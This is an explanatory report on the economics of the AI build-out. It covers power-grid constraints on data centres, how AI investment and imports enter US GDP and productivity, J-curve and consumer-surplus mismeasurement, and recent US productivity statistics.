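Where a grid has spare power stations and lines, a large new customer such as a data centre can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs, according to the IEA. The risk of higher bills is greatest where a utility has to build for a data centre that then arrives late or uses less power than it requested, leaving other customers to pay for the unused equipment.

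Regulators are trying to shift more of the cost to the companies responsible. PJM's amended plan would divide the cost of its special purchase according to the growth in large users' demand in each area. President Trump announced a "ratepayer protection pledge" in his 2026 State of the Union address, under which technology companies would build or pay for their own power plants.

### Federal rules

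US states regulate electricity sales to final customers, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale markets and interstate transmission. Data centres are now so large that connecting one can affect the grid in several states. FERC has therefore opened a rulemaking on a standard process for connecting users of 20 MW or more. Utilities, grid operators and consumer groups disagree about which users should count as large, how to treat power plants on the same site, and who should pay for upgrades.

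FERC has already acted on narrower questions. It ordered PJM to write rules for data centres that share a connection with a power plant. In July 2026 it also set deadlines for data-centre reliability standards (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity auction results compound 'alarm bells'*). It has approved fast-track procedures for power plants, covering more than 50 GW, but these do not increase the supply of turbines or transformers.

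### Britain and China

Britain has the same problem with speculative requests. Developers of about 140 proposed data centres could ask for a total of 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Utilities could not supply all of these data centres within a few years, and have to work out which proposals are real before deciding what to build.

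China has far less trouble with power. Anthropic, which was urging the US government to speed up permits, reported that China added more than 400 GW of capacity in a single year, compared with several dozen in the United States. Much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which run at full output only part of the time, but the gap is still very large. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI centres in 2025 and found that people treated the availability of energy "as a given", Fortune (2025) reported. China's main constraint is chips, because its companies have fewer and less capable ones than their American rivals.

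### How many months of delay?

Sightline's figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose a data centre was due at the end of 2026 and its builders started in the middle of that year. With 12 to 18 months of construction, it would open 6 to 12 months late. If a quarter of capacity were that late, similar to the share of late projects in 2025, the average delay across all planned capacity would be:

0.25 × 6 to 12 months = 1.5 to 3 months

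If half of projects were late, the most that Sightline expected for 2026, the average delay across all projects would be 3 to 6 months. The evidence therefore supports an average delay of roughly 2 to 6 months, with waits of several years at sites that need new transmission lines. Some of this delay comes from permits, financing and local opposition rather than a shortage of electricity.

The effect on AI use may be even smaller, because delays can overlap. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. If a data centre gets its power four months late and its chips three months late, the power shortage adds only one month to the delay.

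## How does spending on data centres enter GDP and productivity?

Building AI infrastructure can raise GDP and output per hour before AI makes any other firm more efficient. Construction work and American-made equipment count as output straight away, and a finished data centre produces a lot with very few staff.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). For 2026, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The total could reach $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter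 alone.

These totals are a poor guide to AI investment in the United States. They include data centres abroad, and land, which national accounts don't count as investment because nobody produced it. They also include Amazon's warehouses. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. But the totals leave out much of what companies lease. Meta is paying only 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent from the joint owners.

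### Where the spending appears in the accounts

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has no separate line for AI, so it counts the cost of a data centre under several categories of investment.

| Part of the project | Category of investment | What else the category includes |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Structures | Offices, shops and factories |
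| Servers | Computers and peripheral equipment | Ordinary office computers |
| Networking gear | Communication equipment | Mobile-phone and broadcasting equipment |
| Software | Intellectual property products | All other business software |
| Power stations and lines | Power structures | Supply to homes and factories |
| Generators and transformers | Industrial equipment | Factory machinery |

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, and $7 billion of that goes on imported servers. Investment rises by 10 and net exports fall by 7, so GDP rises by 3:

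10 − 7 = 3

The $3 billion is the part that people in the United States produced, such as the building, the wiring and the software. Statisticians subtract the imported servers only because they have already counted them in investment, so the imports do not reduce output.

News reports sometimes give only the import side of the GDP calculation. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, reports analysts' calculation that imports of AI equipment "took away" about 1.5 percentage points of US growth in the third quarter of 2026. That figure leaves out the matching rise in investment, so it can't show that growth would have been faster without the imports.

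Goldman Sachs economists believe that imported parts make up roughly 75% of a data centre's cost, while Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of data-centre spending goes on imports, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ. On these figures, a $10 billion project adds between $2.5 billion and $5 billion to GDP.

The effect on growth depends on how much spending changes from the previous year. If the company builds an identical data centre the next year, GDP stays $3 billion higher than it would otherwise be, but the second project adds nothing to growth.

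### The Federal Reserve's estimate

In July 2026 Soto and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, published a method for estimating how much AI investment adds to US growth. They add up the contributions of software, data-centre buildings, power facilities and computers, then adjust for net exports of computers and parts. For each category:

contribution ≈ share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × real growth over the quarter

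If computers make up 1% of GDP and real spending on them rises 5% in a quarter, they contribute 0.01 × 5 × 4 = 0.2 percentage points to annualised growth. A small extra term corrects for compounding, since 1% growth a quarter comes to 4.06% a year, not 4%.

Some imported computers are laptops for households, so the method scales computer imports down by the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. If the United States imported $60 billion of capital goods and $40 billion of consumer goods, the method would subtract only 60% of computer imports from AI investment. Because firms now import so many servers, the share of capital goods may be higher among computers than among other imports. If so, the method subtracts too little and overstates the gain.

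Deciding which categories to include is also a judgement. The method counts all growth in software and power facilities as part of the AI build-out, although much of that growth has other causes, and it leaves out networking gear.

Soto and colleagues found that AI spending, net of imports, made a meaningful but uneven contribution to growth from early 2025 to early 2026, because imports rose sharply in some quarters and offset much of the investment. In the first quarter of 2026, AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualised growth, after net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points (Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026)).

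Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) calculate in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that spending on information technology (IT) grew at annualised rates of 36%, 20% and 5% in the first three quarters of 2025. Computer purchases alone grew by 104%, 62% and 46%. IT added 7.6, 4.5 and 1.3 percentage points to the growth of private fixed investment, which is roughly 18% of GDP. That is about 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2 percentage points of GDP growth before subtracting imports.

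In a later estimate, AI made almost no net contribution. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn used revised figures for the third quarter of 2026 and found that investment in computers and software about equalled imports of computers and semiconductors. This comparison probably understates AI's contribution, because it leaves out buildings and power stations, which are mostly domestic work, and subtracts chips that end up in cars and other products.

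### Why published estimates differ so much

Estimates of how much data centres and AI-related investment added to US growth in 2025 differ widely. S&P Global's *Data center investment moves macro needle* attributes 80% of the growth in private domestic demand in the first half of the year to data centres and other high-tech spending. The St. Louis Fed estimated that AI-related investment contributed 0.97 percentage points to GDP growth in the first three quarters (O'Trakoun (2026), *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*; see also Rubinton and Patro's 2026 study for the bank, *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*). Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution for the year at "basically zero" (TechRadar, *'Basically zero'*).

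| Source | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | First half of 2025 | Share of growth in private domestic demand | 80% |
| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | Contribution of AI-related investment to GDP growth | 0.97 points |
| Hatzius | 2025 | AI investment after subtracting imports | About zero |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | AI investment after subtracting some imports of computers | 0.73 points |
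| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers and software after subtracting imports of computers and chips | About zero |

Much of the range in estimates comes from how they treat imports. Private domestic demand is what American households and firms buy, wherever it was made, so an imported server raises it by the full price. Final sales to private domestic purchasers, a close equivalent, grew at an annual rate of 5.8% in the third quarter of 2026, while GDP grew 4.3% (BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026)). Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* reports that Hatzius's colleague Joseph Briggs suggested analysts may have felt less need to check the story of an AI-driven economy because it was so intuitive.

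The same contribution also sounds more dramatic as a share of growth when growth is slow. A contribution of 0.8 percentage points is 80% of growth in a year when GDP rises 1%, but 20% when it rises 4%.

Researchers also have to decide how much IT spending to attribute to AI. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, published several versions of the calculation, starting with all investment in IT equipment, software and data centres. A narrower approach extends the pre-2023 trend and counts only spending above it, but nobody knows whether that trend would have continued.

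None of these calculations shows what GDP would have been without the AI boom, because builders and lenders who work on data centres might otherwise have worked on something else. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI is drawing construction workers away from other projects, and notes that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since early 2025. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, though Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, attributes that to high mortgage rates.

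Rising share prices, by contrast, add to GDP by making households richer and more willing to spend. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites research that attributes about half of 2025's consumption growth to increased wealth. AI was only one cause of the increase in wealth, but even a fraction of the effect on consumption would be large compared with a net investment contribution close to zero.

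### From data centres to output per hour

Building a data centre adds hours of work as well as output, so it changes output per hour only slightly, and can lower it if the builders produce less per hour than the average worker. The larger effect begins when the data centre opens.

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion in a billion hours, or $100 an hour. A new data centre then adds $1.5 billion of value added with 500 staff, who work a million hours a year between them. Output per hour becomes:

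$101.5 billion ÷ 1.001 billion hours ≈ $101.40

Labour productivity has risen by 1.4%, though no other firm has changed anything. Nearly all of the gain is capital deepening, because almost all of the data centre's income pays for its chips and buildings. Total factor productivity (TFP) would rise if better software let the same staff and servers handle more work.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of the national effect. In the earlier example of rental prices, a dollar of computers had to earn 36 cents a year. If US firms added $200 billion of servers to their stock in a year, capital deepening would contribute:

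0.36 × $200 billion ÷ $24 trillion of nonfarm business output ≈ 0.3%

That is a sizeable addition to annual productivity growth. Growth accounting counts imported servers in full because it measures the capital that firms use, wherever it was made. So even if a boom adds almost nothing to GDP while companies are buying imported chips, it can raise output per hour once the chips are in use.

Servers in a finished building that still lacks a power connection count as capital but produce no output, so they lower measured TFP until they start running. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that services from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment did, but this assumes heavy use of the centres and GPU prices at the time of the calculation. Sales of these services to consumers and foreign customers add to GDP directly, while sales to American firms add to it only if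 those firms produce more or save on other purchases.

Productivity can also rise when workers move to more productive industries. Suppose 900 people produce $80 an hour each and 100 people in technology produce $280, for an average of $100. If ten people move into technology and produce as much as their new colleagues, the average rises to $102, even though no industry has become more productive. If technology firms use more capital and skills, growth accounting attributes part of this gain to those inputs and the rest to TFP.

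### Chip prices, software prices and inflation

GDP growth depends on real investment, so higher prices reduce the effect of a given amount of spending. According to Baker, prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after a long period when they usually fell. If firms spend 50% more on servers and prices rise 13%, real investment rises by about 33%. If prices fall 5% instead, it rises by about 58%.

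Some of the price increase may reflect better chips, and if statisticians miss the improvement, they understate real investment. For imported servers, the error largely cancels out in GDP because it lowers measured investment and imports alike. But the capital stock is still understated, so total factor productivity appears to grow faster than it does.

The build-out has also affected consumer prices. Carollo and colleagues found that higher prices for data-centre inputs and software had been "large enough to boost headline inflation". Data centres compete with households for scarce memory chips, and software companies may be charging customers for new AI features. The New York Fed (2026) found that higher costs were reaching buyers of consumer electronics.

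According to JRJ's account of the Federal Reserve staff paper, consumer prices for a category that includes video, audio and computer equipment rose nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3% a year over the previous three years. If that category made up 2% of consumer spending, this 11-point swing would add about 0.2 percentage points to inflation. Carollo and colleagues describe the total effect so far as noticeable but limited. AI may eventually lower prices by making firms more efficient, but they can't yet see that in the data.

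### Short-lived chips and net output

GDP includes output that merely replaces worn-out or obsolete equipment. Net domestic product subtracts this depreciation, so it is a better guide to what a country can consume without running down its capital.

Alphabet spent about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 on servers and networking gear, which it expects to last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with expected lives of seven to 40 years. Suppose the $10 billion data centre in the import example has servers that last six years and a building that lasts 20. Its annual depreciation is:

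7 ÷ 6 + 3 ÷ 20 ≈ $1.3 billion

If the data centre produces $2 billion of value added a year, it adds $0.7 billion to net output after $1.3 billion of depreciation. An office block that cost the same, produced the same and lasted 40 years would add $1.75 billion. Official productivity figures do not subtract depreciation, so they would show both as equally valuable.

The result depends heavily on how long the chips last. If they became worthless after three years, depreciation would be about $2.5 billion and the data centre would reduce net output. Rents for Nvidia's four-year-old H100 rose in 2026, which is some evidence for a longer life, but chips were scarce at the time.

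### If investment fell

The direct boost to growth would end as soon as spending levelled off. An actual fall would reduce GDP by less than the headlines suggested, because imports would fall too. According to JRJ, Carollo and colleagues expect data-centre investment to exceed $880 billion a year by the end of 2027, based on projects announced by May 2026. If it then halved, and half of the spending went on imports, the direct loss would be:

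0.5 × 0.5 × $880 billion = $220 billion

That is about 0.7% of a $32 trillion economy. Productivity would respond more slowly, since existing data centres could keep running. If servers last six years and none were replaced, about a sixth of an evenly aged stock would retire each year, and capital deepening would gradually reverse. If demand for AI also collapsed, idle servers would lower measured TFP at once.

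The indirect effects could be larger. On 30 October 2026, worries about AI spending and a poor forecast from Intel helped reduce the value of companies in the Nasdaq 100 index by more than $1 trillion, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. A lasting fall on that scale would lead some households to spend less. However, other investment might recover. Horwich (2026) explains in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that data-centre investment pushes interest rates up, so a slump in it would tend to lower them and make it cheaper to build homes.

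## Which gains do official statistics miss, or record late?

Statisticians record the building of a data centre almost at once, but they record some of what AI does for other firms years late and miss some of it entirely. Such errors distort measured productivity growth only if their size relative to output changes over time. If official figures missed 5% of output every year, they would understate the level of output but get its growth rate right. If they missed 5% one year and 6% the next, they would understate growth by about one percentage point.

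### Uncounted investment and the J-curve

Statisticians count a firm's purchase of a machine or software licence as investment, but they usually treat the wages it pays staff to redesign a process or learn a new tool as an ordinary cost. Yet this work also creates a lasting asset, a form of intangible capital. For AI, Brookings' *Counting AI* lists assets such as curated company data, collections of tested instructions for models, and systems for checking models' answers.

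Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, showed that this omission makes measured growth in total factor productivity (TFP) too low at first and too high later. While firms are building the assets, official figures leave out part of what they produce. Once the assets are in use, the figures leave out an input and count its contribution as TFP.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers and produces $10 million a year. Ten of them spend a year redesigning how it handles orders, so recorded output falls to $9 million. The new process is worth the $1 million the firm gave up to build it. The next year the ten return to their usual work, and the process adds $150,000 to annual output.

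| | Before | Redesign year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | $10m | $9m | $10.15m |
| Uncounted investment | 0 | $1m | 0 |
| True output | $10m | $10m | $10.15m |
| Recorded TFP growth | – | −10% | +13% |
| True TFP growth | – | 0% | 0% |

The firm has given up $1 million of output for an asset that brings in 15% a year, much as if it had bought a machine. Its true TFP never changes, but recorded TFP falls by 10%, then rises by 13% and ends 1.5% too high. Plotted over time, the error falls below zero and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

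In a whole economy, some firms are building these assets while others already use them. The net error is:

recorded − true TFP growth = (uncounted capital's share of output × its growth) − (uncounted investment's share of output × (its growth − recorded TFP growth))

Early on, uncounted investment might be 1% of output and the assets built so far might earn 0.5% of output, with both growing 40% a year. If recorded TFP grows 1%, the error is:

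0.005 × 40 − 0.01 × (40 − 1) ≈ −0.2 percentage points

Years later, investment might be 3% of output and growing only 5% a year, while the assets earn 3% of output and grow 10%:

0.03 × 10 − 0.03 × (5 − 1) ≈ +0.2 percentage points

Official figures understate growth mainly when uncounted investment, such as spending on reorganisation, is rising fast. If firms spend the same amount every year, even a large one, the figures do not understate growth for that reason.

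### How large is the J-curve?

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred the value of the uncounted assets from share prices. If investors value a company $10 higher for each $1 of software it owns, the other $9 presumably reflects training, processes and other assets that came with the software. The researchers had no company-level data on software or computers, so they assumed this 10-to-1 ratio. Earlier research had put it at about 12 to 1, with a wide margin of error.

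On that assumption, US TFP was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. Most of the adjustment came from software. Research and development made little difference, because firms had invested in it at a steady rate for decades. The gap had built up over a long time, and between 2005 and 2017 official figures understated annual growth by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Uncounted investment linked to AI explains little of the slowdown in US GDP growth since the early 2000s. Companies invested $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016. To account for the slowdown, they would have had to make another $2.70 to $4.10 of uncounted investment for each of those dollars. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought this was possible for 2017, but not for earlier years, when firms spent far less on AI.

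A newer estimate is much larger. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to listed companies in five countries from 2006 to 2020. It found that official figures understated US TFP growth by as much as 1.6 percentage points in 2019, mostly because of software. The errors were much smaller in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and Japan's was close to zero after the early 2010s. If this is right, Europe is further behind the United States than official figures show.

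Both estimates depend on share prices, so if investors overvalue technology companies, the uncounted assets will look larger than they are. When a country's data implied that an asset had no uncounted investment attached to it, Bounfour and colleagues treated the result as an anomaly and used the five-country average instead. This choice is questionable, though they report that their conclusions hold without it. Bijnens, Konings and Putseys provide firmer support in *Unveiling the J-curve*. They measured Belgian firms' spending on intangibles from records of sales between businesses and found a J-curve within individual firms.

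None of these estimates isolates the effect of the AI tools that firms have adopted since 2022, but counting workers gives a rough idea of how large it could be. For official statistics to miss one percentage point of growth in a year, uncounted investment has to rise by about 1% of output. That is roughly equivalent to 1.6 million of America's 160 million workers leaving their normal work to redesign processes and to train and test AI. For the statistics to miss another point the next year, a further 1.6 million would have to join them. An effect of one or two tenths of a percentage point seems much more plausible.

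### Could the J-curve excuse any weak figure?

Productivity figures alone cannot disprove the J-curve theory, because its supporters can read weak growth as a sign of uncounted investment and strong growth as a sign that the investment is paying off. Brynjolfsson already argues that the United States is entering the rising part of the curve, The Decoder reported.

Uncounted investment could not be hiding much growth if few people were redesigning work or training for AI and their number was barely growing. Surveys of working hours could test this, but existing surveys mostly measure AI use. Use is still light and narrow at most firms, so those firms have probably not reorganised much around AI.

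Output per hour offers another test. If firms that redesigned their work in 2024 and 2025 created a valuable asset, they should produce noticeably more per hour by about 2028 than similar firms that didn't redesign theirs. If they don't, statisticians were right to treat the effort as a cost.

The J-curve theory also applies only to investment that statisticians leave out, and they already count software as capital. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) attributes half of US labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 to the production and use of software and to research on it. Any J-curve effect from AI would be in addition to that contribution.

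### Free chatbots and consumer surplus

GDP values services at the price people pay, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it. Suppose an AI company spends $100 on electricity and rented servers to answer questions from free users. Its suppliers produce $100 more, but its own value added falls by $100 because those users pay nothing, so GDP doesn't change.

Most people use chatbots for free. In spring 2025, about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's estimated 400 million weekly users were paying for its standard subscription, according to *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025). Free use can reduce GDP. If someone asks a chatbot to draft a letter instead of paying a lawyer $300, recorded output falls by $300. The lawyer also works fewer hours, so output per hour barely changes.

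Economists call the benefit to users consumer surplus, which is the most people would pay for something minus what they do pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated it in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) by asking representative samples of US adults how much money they would accept to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that the answers already take the subscription price into account, because someone who gives up a chatbot no longer has to pay for it.

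The average answer rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and the number of adult users from 98 million to 115 million. The annual surplus in March 2026 was therefore:

115 million × $124.50 × 12 ≈ $172 billion

That estimate of consumer surplus was up from $116 billion in July 2025, according to *What is Generative AI Worth?*. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate of $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion of US revenue from generative AI at four leading companies.

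A minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the total. The median user would give up chatbots for $11.40 a month, less than a tenth of the average, so the total depends heavily on whether the highest answers are realistic. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

GDP excludes this surplus by design, including the surplus from clean water and antibiotics, although most people would pay far more for them than they cost. Adding the surplus for AI alone would make AI look more important than older technologies that were worth more. GDP-B, which some of the same economists have proposed for use alongside GDP, would count the benefits of free and new goods more broadly.

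Official statistics omit the total surplus from chatbots, which grew by less than 0.2% of US GDP between the two surveys. The omission matters for judging how much AI improves people's lives, but little for measuring productivity at work. If an employee uses a free chatbot to produce more for an employer, official statistics count the extra sales like any others.

### Prices and quality

Statisticians sometimes separate changes in quality from changes in price by following the price of an identical item from month to month. For computers and other products that change quickly, they may instead estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, a method called hedonic adjustment.

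Improvements in AI are hard to measure because models change every few months and companies often add AI features to existing software without changing the price. Brookings points out that statistical agencies may then use a general price index for software or value the product at what it cost to make. Both approaches can miss improvements and understate real output.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, calculated how far AI prices fall after a full adjustment for quality. The price per token of a model with a given score on benchmark tests fell to about 1/35 of its level each year. But models were also using 2.2 times as many tokens per answer, so the price of an answer fell to:

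2.2 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.06 of its level a year earlier, a fall of 94%

As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that real US GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all of the improvement had passed into final output. Test scores are a poor measure of what AI is worth to its users, an objection that Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) also raises. A manager who needs a summary of one report gets little extra value from a model that could summarise 16 for the same money.

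A more modest adjustment raises GDP growth by much less, about 0.1 percentage points. It assumes that American households spend $30 billion a year on AI subscriptions, about 0.1% of GDP, that each dollar buys twice as much useful service as a year earlier, and that statisticians miss the improvement entirely.

In professional services, recorded productivity growth can depend on whether the price index tracks hourly rates or the price of the finished work. Suppose a lawyer charges $400 an hour and needs ten hours to write a contract. With AI the job takes five hours, and the bill falls from $4,000 to $2,000. If the index tracks hourly rates, it shows no price change, so recorded output halves and output per hour stays the same. If it tracks the price of the contract, it shows a 50% fall, so recorded output stays the same and output per hour doubles.

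In health care, statisticians often measure output by its cost or revenue, so they can miss improvements in treatment. Counting patients instead would still leave out much of the benefit. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, it would have captured the time radiologists saved but not the extra cancers they found.

Valuing output at cost causes a bigger problem in government. If public services made up 15% of an economy and AI cut their costs by 2% without changing the services, recorded GDP would fall by 0.3%. The headline US productivity figure excludes government, but GDP per hour for the whole economy would not show the gain.

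Official statistics can also overstate the gains from AI. If a bank replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot that customers dislike, and the price index ignores the worse service, recorded productivity is too high. GDP also leaves out some harms from AI, such as a greater risk of cyberattacks or the lost value of creative work that AI companies copied without payment.

### AI bought as an input

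Businesses buy much of the AI that companies sell and use it to produce other goods and services, so any recorded gain appears in the buyer's industry. Suppose an insurer pays $1 million a year for a claims-processing system that could save $3 million in staff costs. If it cuts staff and keeps the remaining $2 million as profit, its value added falls by the $1 million fee, but its hours fall by a larger proportion, so its output per hour rises. If it instead keeps the same staff and settles claims faster at the same premium, its value added falls by the fee while its hours stay the same. Its recorded productivity then falls, unless statisticians count faster settlement as an improvement when they calculate the price index.

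An error in the price of AI mostly cancels out when the buyers are domestic businesses. If statisticians miss a fall in price, they record too little real output for the AI company and too little real input for its customers. The AI industry looks less productive than it is, and the customers' industries look more productive than they are, but GDP is unaffected. This is an important reason Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound is so far from a realistic estimate.

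The errors do not cancel when the supplier is abroad. If British firms buy American AI services and the Office for National Statistics misses a fall in their quality-adjusted price, it subtracts too little for imports and so overstates British real output.

Official tables also make it hard to see which industries use AI. According to *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026), the Bureau of Economic Analysis has no product category for AI alone, although it tracks three kinds of blade for powered woodworking saws. The bureau counts AI purchases under broad categories such as software and computer services. Even detailed figures would not show changes in how people work. Coyle and Poquiz note that similar tables for the Industrial Revolution would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the rise of the factory.

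### What statistical agencies are changing

The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for GDP, lists AI as a distinct type of software. It also recommends counting data as an asset, valued at the cost of producing it. Countries that adopt this rule will record more investment and a higher level of GDP. Their GDP growth rate will change only if investment in data grows faster or slower than the rest of the economy.

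Valuing data at cost misses any rise in value that comes without new spending. For example, a company's customer records may become far more valuable when a better model can learn from them. Statisticians may also be slow to adopt the new rules. They took decades to start counting research and development as investment after first proposing it.

Staff at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis have described how they could build a satellite account for AI, a separate set of figures on AI activity across many industries. They would choose the relevant products, estimate AI's share of each and calculate how much output and employment AI accounts for. The agency already does this for the digital economy, which made up 10% of US GDP in 2022.

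The statistical agency lacks price indexes for AI products, and its data on chips and software don't separate out AI. It might have to buy private data or use the accounts of companies such as Nvidia. Highfill and colleagues warn that new government surveys would take many years. A satellite account would show how large the AI industry is but would not correct the headline figure.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has started to compare productivity growth in industries that are more and less exposed to AI. Brookings proposes creating an index of AI use that draws on token counts from AI companies, and adding questions about AI to surveys of how people spend their time. These surveys could also help test the J-curve if they separated the hours people spend reorganising work from the hours they spend producing.

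### Has the error grown?

Economists had a similar argument about the sharp fall in US TFP growth after 2004, when smartphones, social media and free online services were spreading. Some suspected that official figures were missing the benefits. But this could explain the slowdown only if the figures missed more growth after 2004 than before.

The J-curve fails this test. The table compares official TFP growth with Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's adjusted estimates.

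| Period | Official TFP growth per year | Adjusted for uncounted intangibles | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63% | 2.20% | 0.57 points |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40% | 0.71% | 0.31 points |
| Slowdown | 1.23 points | 1.49 points | |

Official figures were too low in both periods, but the error was larger in the first, so correcting it makes the slowdown worse. This result assumes that each dollar of software came with the same amount of uncounted investment in both periods. If firms needed more reorganisation per dollar of software after 2004, uncounted investment could explain some of the slowdown.

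Free services do not explain the slowdown either. Including the benefits of Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth between 2004 and 2017, according to Collis, who helped to develop GDP-B. Other research comparing countries found that the size of the slowdown had little to do with how much output could be going unmeasured in their digital sectors. Korinek and McKelvey accept that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown.

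Goldman Sachs economists estimated in September 2025 that AI had added about $160 billion to US economic activity since 2022, but that official GDP had recorded only $45 billion of it, Fortune (2025) reported. The missing $115 billion amounts to about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. That is large enough to matter in an economy where productivity grows about 2% a year, but far too small to mean that official statistics are missing a boom.

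Korinek and McKelvey think errors in measuring AI have little effect on the headline figures today, but they expect the problem to grow. Better computer chips and free websites still needed people to use them, which limited how much output statisticians could miss. That limit would not apply to AI that replaces workers. They put the AI sector's value added at about $250 billion in 2025, or 0.8% of US GDP, after growth of about 145% a year. Two more years at that pace would take it to between 4% and 5% of GDP, and the same percentage error in measuring its output would then distort GDP five or six times as much.

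## Do the official figures show an effect of AI yet?

US output per hour grew 2.1% a year between late 2019 and mid-2026, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Some economists think AI explains part of the increase. Others reply that productivity growth sped up before firms used much AI, and that 2.1% only matches the average since 1947. The figures are compatible with a small effect from AI, but they vary too much from year to year to confirm one.

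### The American figures since 2019

The table gives annual growth in labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP). The entries for 2020 are rough because they are inferred from the averages for 2019 to 2025.

| Year | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 5% | slightly below zero |
| 2021 | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| 2022 | −1.5% | −1.1% |
| 2023 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
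| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

We can learn little about technology from the first three years. Chad Syverson, who wrote the Economic Innovation Group's guide to the subject, thinks productivity rose and fell during the pandemic mostly because of changes in who was working and how intensively firms used their staff and equipment. From 2023 to 2025, labour productivity grew by an average of 2.4% a year.

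Estimates of TFP growth can change considerably even after the year has ended. The estimate for private business in 2024, which includes farms, dipped before it rose from 1.3% to 1.6%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) put TFP's contribution to 2024 output growth at 1.1 percentage points. The preliminary estimate of 0.8% for 2025 could change as much.

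Productivity growth seemed to slow during 2026, though the quarterly rates show that the decline was not steady. Fleming's *Q1 2026* reports that productivity rose 2.9% from a year earlier in the first quarter, based on the first estimate. The year-over-year increase was 2.2% in the second quarter and 2.1% in the third, and the bureau later raised the third-quarter figure to 2.4%.

| Quarter | Annualised growth in output per hour |
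|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | about 4% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% |

These rates come from releases of different dates, and the first is inferred from the others. Growth over four quarters is roughly the average of their annualised rates:

To the first quarter of 2026: (4 + 5.2 + 1.6 + 0.8) ÷ 4 ≈ 2.9%

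To the third quarter of 2026: (1.6 + 0.8 + 2.1 + 4.9) ÷ 4 ≈ 2.4%

The annual rate fell because two very strong quarters from mid-2025 dropped out of the calculation. The weakest quarters, around the turn of the year, are in both averages.

### Adjusting for how hard firms work

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a TFP series, developed by the economist John Fernald, that tries to remove the effect of utilisation, or how hard firms work their staff and machines:

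adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilisation

Nobody measures utilisation directly for the whole economy, so Fernald infers it largely from the length of the working week. When orders rise, firms often ask for longer hours before hiring, and they probably run their machines longer and expect more effort at the same time. If TFP grew 1.5% in a year when utilisation rose 1%, adjusted TFP would have grown 0.5%.

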